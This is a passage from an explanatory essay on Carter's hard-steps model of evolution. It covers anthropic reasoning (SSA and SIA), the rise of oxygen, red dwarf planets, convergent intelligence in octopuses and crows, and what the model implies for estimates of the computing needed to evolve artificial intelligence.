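Hanson grants that any of the known transitions could have been an enabling or a delay step. But he thinks that without hard steps, it would be "a remarkable coincidence" for them to be spaced about evenly, with gaps similar to the time the Earth has left. The even spacing is weak evidence, because the dates fit any particular number of steps only loosely. But the time left needs explaining. Geological processes that took 4 billion years could just as well have taken 40 million or 400 billion, unless something ties them to the life of the Sun.

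Carter's three cases also apply to the time a planet takes to gain enough oxygen for intelligent life. If planets like ours usually gain it much faster than the Earth did, most observers should arrive early, and our late arrival is odd. If they usually take far longer than their stars keep them habitable, few ever have observers, and intelligent life is rare for geological reasons. If they usually take about as long as the Earth did, the oxygenation time happens to match the star's lifetime, though the two are unrelated. Mills and colleagues suggest that the Earth may have been slower than other inhabited planets. That would remove the need for hard steps to explain our late arrival, but it would make us unusually late among observers, which Carter wanted to avoid.

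Watson (2025) discusses another alternative with the same problem in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*. Complex life might need many small innovations, each leading predictably to the next. A thousand steps averaging 4.5 million years each would take 4.5 billion years, give or take only about 0.14 billion. This would explain a long and reliable delay, but not why its length is close to the Sun's useful lifetime. Watson prefers hard steps, partly because they also give the simplest explanation of the Fermi paradox, the absence of any sign of other civilisations. Mills and colleagues answer that astronomers have searched too little for this absence to be puzzling.

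Carter dismissed the middle case because nobody knew even roughly how long evolution should take, but some processes that may have controlled oxygen, such as the cooling of the Earth's interior, are known to take billions of years. If one of them set the pace of evolution, it would be only a modest coincidence that evolution's timescale matched the Sun's lifetime to within a factor of two or so. But no one has shown that any of them did. In some models, oxygen builds up in the air within about 100,000 years of the first photosynthesis that releases it, while in others the buildup is delayed for hundreds of millions of years until volcanoes or the crust change.

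Mills and colleagues accept that their proposal depends on how probable the rise of oxygen was in the time available. If it was improbable, it was itself a hard step, though a geological one, and a version of Carter's model survives. They say they have offered a testable alternative to the model but have not refuted it.

A direct link between a star's lifetime and the pace of evolution would remove the coincidence. The astrophysicist Mario Livio proposed one in *How Rare Are Extraterrestrial Civilizations and When Did They Emerge?* (1999). As he explains in *Cosmology and Life*, complex life on land may have to wait for an ozone layer, which needs oxygen, and the first oxygen comes from starlight splitting water. Hotter stars give off more of the ultraviolet light that splits water, and they also die sooner, so the wait for land life would depend on the kind of star. Long-lived stars are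 more numerous, so if the wait takes up a growing share of a star's life as lifetimes get longer, most civilisations will appear around stars that last only just long enough. Our late arrival would then be normal, even without hard steps.

*On The Timescale Forcing in Astrobiology* (2007) builds on Livio's idea and concludes that one planet is too little evidence for Carter's pessimism. Livio's idea shows that a star's lifetime and the time intelligence takes to evolve need not be independent, but it fits the Earth poorly, because nearly all our oxygen came from photosynthesis and very little from ultraviolet sunlight splitting water.

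### Observations that could settle it

A second origin of life would be the clearest evidence that life starts easily. If the average wait were 1,000 billion years, the chance of another origin within 4 billion years would be 0.4%, and lower for longer waits. Finding one would therefore rule out the very slow rates that we can't exclude from our own origin alone. We would learn little from failing to find one on Earth, since existing life may have eaten or outcompeted any newcomer. Microbes on Mars would count only if they were unrelated to life here, since life may have travelled between the two planets. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that any life on Mars will turn out to share our ancestry.

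Laboratory work could test the later steps. If biologists found an easy route from simple cells to eukaryotes, that step would no longer be a candidate hard step. Mills and colleagues also want researchers to establish what conditions each innovation needed and when those conditions first existed on Earth. If better dates showed that innovations kept appearing soon after their conditions were met, slow environmental change would become the better explanation for our late arrival. Long gaps would count against it.

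Telescopes may eventually test the proposal on other planets. If no step was hard, Mills and colleagues expect young rocky planets to have air like the early Earth's and older ones to have oxygen-rich air, with signs of technology common on planets that are old enough. If photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen is a hard step, signs of simple life could be common but oxygen-rich air rare. If life itself is hard, both should be rare. Finding many planets with air rich in oxygen made by life would show that the Earth's path to oxygen was not a matter of luck, but eukaryotes and intelligence could still be hard steps.

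Red dwarfs, small stars that last about a trillion years, offer a test of the hard-steps model. A window 200 times longer than ours makes completing two hard steps 40,000 times more likely, and completing four over a billion times more likely. If planets around red dwarfs were as suitable as the Earth, nearly all observers should live there, but we don't. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that something makes these planets at least 10,000 times less suitable for complex life. The cause might be flares, or that such planets often keep the same side facing their star. If red dwarf planets turn out to be good places for complex life, it will be hard to maintain both that our history depended on several hard steps and that we are typical observers.

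## What does the model say about how hard intelligence is to evolve or to build?

Some people cite human evolution as evidence that engineers can build a machine as intelligent as a person. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that animal brains show intelligence is possible, just as birds, bats and insects showed flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument two premises, that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, without miracles, and that if evolution can do that, we probably can too, before long.

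*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom 2012) separates two versions of this argument. In one, a blind process produced intelligence, so the problem can't be very difficult, and engineers should be able to solve it by some method of their own. In the other, engineers copy evolution by running simulated natural selection on fast computers until intelligence appears. Both versions assume that intelligence wasn't extremely hard to evolve, and Carter's model puts that assumption in doubt.

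Shulman and Bostrom test the assumption with two imaginary cases. In the easy case, brains can improve by small steps all the way to human level, and most planets with life produce an intelligent species. In the hard case, workable designs are so rare that only one planet with life in 10<sup>1000</sup> produces one. As in Bostrom's telepathic survey, every civilisation in either case would report that evolution had produced intelligence on its planet, so we can't infer which case we are in from the fact that we evolved.

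Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* contrasts intelligence with sonar. A species doesn't need sonar to wonder how sonar evolved. Suppose that either 1% or 100% of planets with observers have animals with sonar. Finding sonar on Earth multiplies the odds of the second theory over the first by 100. Finding intelligence on Earth has no such effect, because all observers would find intelligence on their own planet, however rarely it evolves.

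### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

This objection relies on the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), which says we should reason as if we were chosen at random from all the observers who actually exist. Some philosophers add the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), which says that our existence favours hypotheses with more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or 1,000 if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room and knows the set-up. You then discover that your room is one of the first ten.

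| | Odds before you see your room number | Odds after you find it is between 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | even | 100 to 1 for heads |
| SSA with SIA | 100 to 1 for tails | even |

Under SSA alone, your existence is not evidence about how the coin landed. Being in one of the first ten rooms is evidence for heads, because everyone is in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails. Under SIA, your existence is evidence for tails, because tails creates 100 times as many people, and this cancels the evidence from your room number.

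SSA doesn't change the odds between the easy and hard cases. SIA multiplies the odds for the easy case by 10<sup>1000</sup>, because that many times more planets would have people like us if intelligence were easy. Even if other evidence made the hard case a trillion trillion times more likely than the easy one, the easy case would still be 10<sup>976</sup> times more likely after applying SIA.

SIA doesn't favour the fastest possible evolution, because it counts only observers who see what we see, including a late arrival. For a single random step, weighting each hypothesis by how many planets succeed cancels the earlier correction for selection and leaves

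λe<sup>−λt</sup>.

Given that intelligence took 4.5 billion years to evolve on Earth, the self-indication assumption (SIA) gives the most weight to an average wait of 4.5 billion years. A wait of 1,000 billion years gets about 1/80 as much weight, and each further tenfold increase in the wait cuts the weight tenfold. SIA therefore favours the middle case that Carter dismissed as a coincidence, and it would reverse the pessimistic result that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reached in 2021.

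The lack of any sign of aliens complicates this. SIA favours theories on which civilisations are common but never spread, since these allow many observers who see no aliens. Shulman and Bostrom add that if computer simulations of people could be conscious, SIA would count them as observers too. A few civilisations per galaxy might then use most of the available computing resources, so making intelligence easier to evolve would add few observers. SIA still almost rules out the hard case, but it allows intelligence to be some powers of ten rarer than once per solar system.

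The usual complaint against SIA is that it settles a factual question with almost no evidence. It also makes us certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, if we gave that idea any probability to begin with. One reader of *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* blamed this certainty on careless use of infinity rather than on SIA.

SSA has a different weakness. Someone has to choose the class of observers, and there is no agreed way to do it. If the class in the coin toss contains only people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms, the odds stay even instead of moving to 100 to 1.

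### Clever animals outside our own line

Under SSA, the useful evidence consists of things that observers were not bound to find. We were bound to find intelligence in our own line of descent, but we could easily have found the rest of the animal kingdom much duller than it is. Shulman and Bostrom point to several animals that developed complex cognition separately from us:

| Animals | Last ancestor shared with humans | Abilities |
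|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | at least 560 million years ago | memory, visual communication, tool use |
| Crows and ravens | about 300 million years ago | making tools, deceiving rivals to protect hidden food |
| Elephants | about 100 million years ago | tool use, a sense of number, passing the mirror test |

The ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. One of its descendants, a crow called Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. If getting from the worm to this level of intelligence took enormous luck, we would not expect it to have happened several times on one planet.

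The argument doesn't cover what came before the worm. All these animals have neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once, so neurons could have been arbitrarily unlikely to evolve. The shared ancestor may also have had some inconspicuous feature that made large brains possible later, as happened with eyes. Humans, octopuses and flies have very different eyes, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, and the shared ancestor already had both.

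It doesn't cover the last stretch to human intelligence either. The brains of crows and octopuses may work in ways that can't be extended to human-level intelligence, as a chess program can beat any human player but can't do anything else. No other living species has reached our level, but this is weak evidence of difficulty, since the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Humans have taken over the niche of the dominant tool-user, and all other hominins are extinct.

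Shulman's argument leaves three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a wormlike ancestor. That ancestor's nervous system may, by luck, have been unusually easy to build on, an advantage all its descendants share. Or there may be a hard step between clever animals and humans.

### How many hard steps could be recent?

The dates put a limit on the number of hard steps in that last stretch. Suppose there were four hard steps in all, and the last was the arrival of human intelligence. The other three then fall at random over the previous 4.5 billion years, and the chance that at least one of them lies in the last x billion years is

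1 − (1 − x/4.5)<sup>3</sup>.

With seven hard steps the power is 6 instead of 3:

| Period | Chance of another hard step, if there were four | If there were seven |
|---|---|---|
| Since the split from chimpanzees (6 million years) | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Since the ancestor shared with elephants (100 million) | 7% | 13% |
| Since the ancestor shared with crows (300 million) | 19% | 34% |
| Since the ancestor shared with octopuses (560 million) | 33% | 55% |

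Two hard steps since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees would therefore be a remarkable coincidence. Shulman thinks it unlikely that there has been more than one since the first primates, which he dates to between 55 and 85 million years ago. With four hard steps in all, the chance of a second one in that time is 4% to 6%. The model limits the number of hard steps much less over the whole history of complex brains, where the chance of another is one in three.

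Intelligence may be hard to evolve, but the timing of human evolution rules out hundreds of separate unlikely steps. If our ancestors had needed that many, we would have appeared just before the end of Earth's habitable period.

The dates don't rule out a single recent step, though, and as with Hanson's locks, they can't show how hard it was. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests that apes became human too quickly for this to have been a hard step, since the typical gap between hard steps is hundreds of millions of years. But the wait for a step starts when its requirements are met, which may be long before our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If a brain like a monkey's or a crow's was enough to start from, tens or hundreds of millions of years passed before the step happened. The short time since the split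 from chimpanzees counts against a hard step only if the requirements were first met in apes.

A single step might also count as several hard steps. In his blog post *Try-Menu-Combo Filter Steps*, Hanson supposes that evolution needs a particular combination of eyes, hands, stomach and other parts, and that each of the right parts becomes available at a random time. If m such parts are needed, the chance of success grows as t<sup>m</sup>, as it would for m hard steps in a row. The fossils would show steady progress as new parts appeared, much as they do for the last half billion years. Hanson thought this could mean that something about humans was hard after all. But the combined step would also take as long, on average, as m separate hard steps. If it counted as three hard steps out of four in a window of 5.5 billion years, it would take an average of 3.3 billion years, far longer than the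 half billion it was meant to explain.

Dead ends are a more serious gap in the argument, because they don't affect the dates. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, and that the first kind to appear shuts out the rest. If only one kind in a billion can evolve into an intelligent brain, almost none of these planets will ever produce intelligence. On the few that do, the steps will have ordinary dates. Hanson calls this a try-once step, and the formula (t/T)<sup>n</sup> doesn't count it.

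### Codes that need a reader

*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* suggests two places where evolution may get stuck in much this way: the origin of the genetic code and the origin of symbolic language. The difficulty in both cases is that a code is useless without something to read it. Cells read their genes with molecular machinery, and the genes themselves contain the instructions for that machinery. If C is the code and I is its interpreter, each depends on the other:

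I = f(C) and C = g(I).

Evolution has to produce a pair that meets both conditions, and either half is of little use alone. Language poses a similar problem, because a symbol means nothing until several individuals interpret it the same way.

The paper uses game theory to explain how a population might come close to a shared code and then lose it. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters who cooperate can catch a stag, but a hunter whose partner doesn't turn up gets nothing. Hunters who don't trust each other do better to chase hares alone. There is an unstable balance between general cooperation and general mistrust, and a small disturbance can send the population either way. Species that move towards mistrust may settle into a stable way of life without the code. Honeybees, for example, dance to show each other where food is, but they can't embed one message in another or keep a record of what they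 danced.

Life may have to cross a threshold like the genetic code early or not at all. For example, early organisms that came to depend on RNA for their chemistry might have lost the chance to evolve coded proteins. This would help explain why the code seems to have appeared so early. All known life has essentially the same genetic code, so the last common ancestor must already have had it, perhaps only 0.2 billion years after the oceans formed. If the code and language were the only two hard steps, and both happened through ordinary random search, the code would appear that early only about 5% of the time.

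But if the threshold was a brief opportunity instead of a long search, we can't infer from its date how improbable it was, and the limits in the table above don't apply. The paper doesn't estimate the probability either. The games show how a population could fail to reach a shared code, but not how often that would happen, and the paper presents the whole idea as a conjecture.

### The cost of replaying evolution

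If luck like this was necessary, estimates of the computing power needed to evolve an artificial intelligence could be far too low. Shulman and Bostrom began with 10<sup>19</sup> insects, gave each one the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to allow for other animals, which makes 10<sup>25</sup> neurons alive at a time. Simulating a billion years of their activity in one year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. (The operations per second they list for each neuron imply a lower end of about 10<sup>34</sup>.) The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10<sup>16</sup>.

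Engineers simulating evolution could avoid much of its waste, such as the endless contest between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computing needed by five orders of magnitude or 25, and they doubted that it would be enough to make the simulation practical.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used evolution as one of six ways to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. She assumed the typical animal was tiny, like a nematode worm. A population of about 10<sup>21</sup> of these, each performing 10,000 operations per second, would perform 10<sup>41</sup> operations in 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. Performing the same number in one year would take about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> operations per second, which is towards the lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range.

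Cotra gave only about a 10% chance that the task would need more computation than this. She noted that AI had already matched some animal skills, such as recognising objects, with vastly less computation than evolution used. Natural populations are also much larger than an efficient search would need, and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. These are good reasons to think engineers can search more efficiently than evolution did, but they aren't evidence about whether evolution's search would have failed on almost any other planet.

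*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, uses the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun to get an upper limit of 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> operations, a little below Cotra's 10<sup>41</sup>. But this too covers only one planet's history. According to the LessWrong question, we should divide such a figure by the chance that one planet's history produces intelligence. If evolution succeeds on one planet in a million, 10<sup>41</sup> operations become 10<sup>47</sup>. If it succeeds on one in 10<sup>1000</sup>, no computer could ever repeat it.

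That correction is too large if the lucky steps came before the part of evolution that engineers want to repeat. Engineers don't need to evolve life or complex cells, so only hard steps after the first nervous systems make their task harder. The evidence from octopuses and crows therefore gives more reason for optimism about building AI than about finding intelligent life elsewhere.

The correction can also be too large because engineers can keep a simulation running after a planet's time would have run out. Suppose the replay includes two hard steps, each with an average wait 1,000 times as long as the history being simulated. Only about one planet in 2 million would complete both in time, so repeating the history from scratch would take about 2 million attempts. A single simulation left running would complete both steps, on average, in 2,000 times the length of that history. Running a simulation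 for longer doesn't help if it has reached a dead end.

AI developers have not tried to replay evolution. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, roughly the number that Cotra's figures imply all the animal brains on Earth perform in a hundredth of a second. Progress since then has been faster than she expected. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that effective computing power, which includes better algorithms, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, while her forecast and a later revision of it assumed 3.6. It also cites tests by the evaluation group METR in which AI systems progressed from tasks that take people seconds to tasks that take hours, approaching a full day.

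These results support the premise that engineers can build what evolution built. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, anyone confident enough of that doesn't need an argument from evolution. The results are very weak evidence of how improbable our own evolution was, because something easy to build can be hard to evolve. People make wheels easily, but Carter knew of no organism that had evolved one, and Shulman lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as other things easier for us than for evolution.

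The success of AI is some evidence against the idea that workable designs for intelligence are extremely rare. But developers trained these systems largely on text and code written by people. This training supplied human language and a great deal of human knowledge, so the systems didn't have to develop language on their own.
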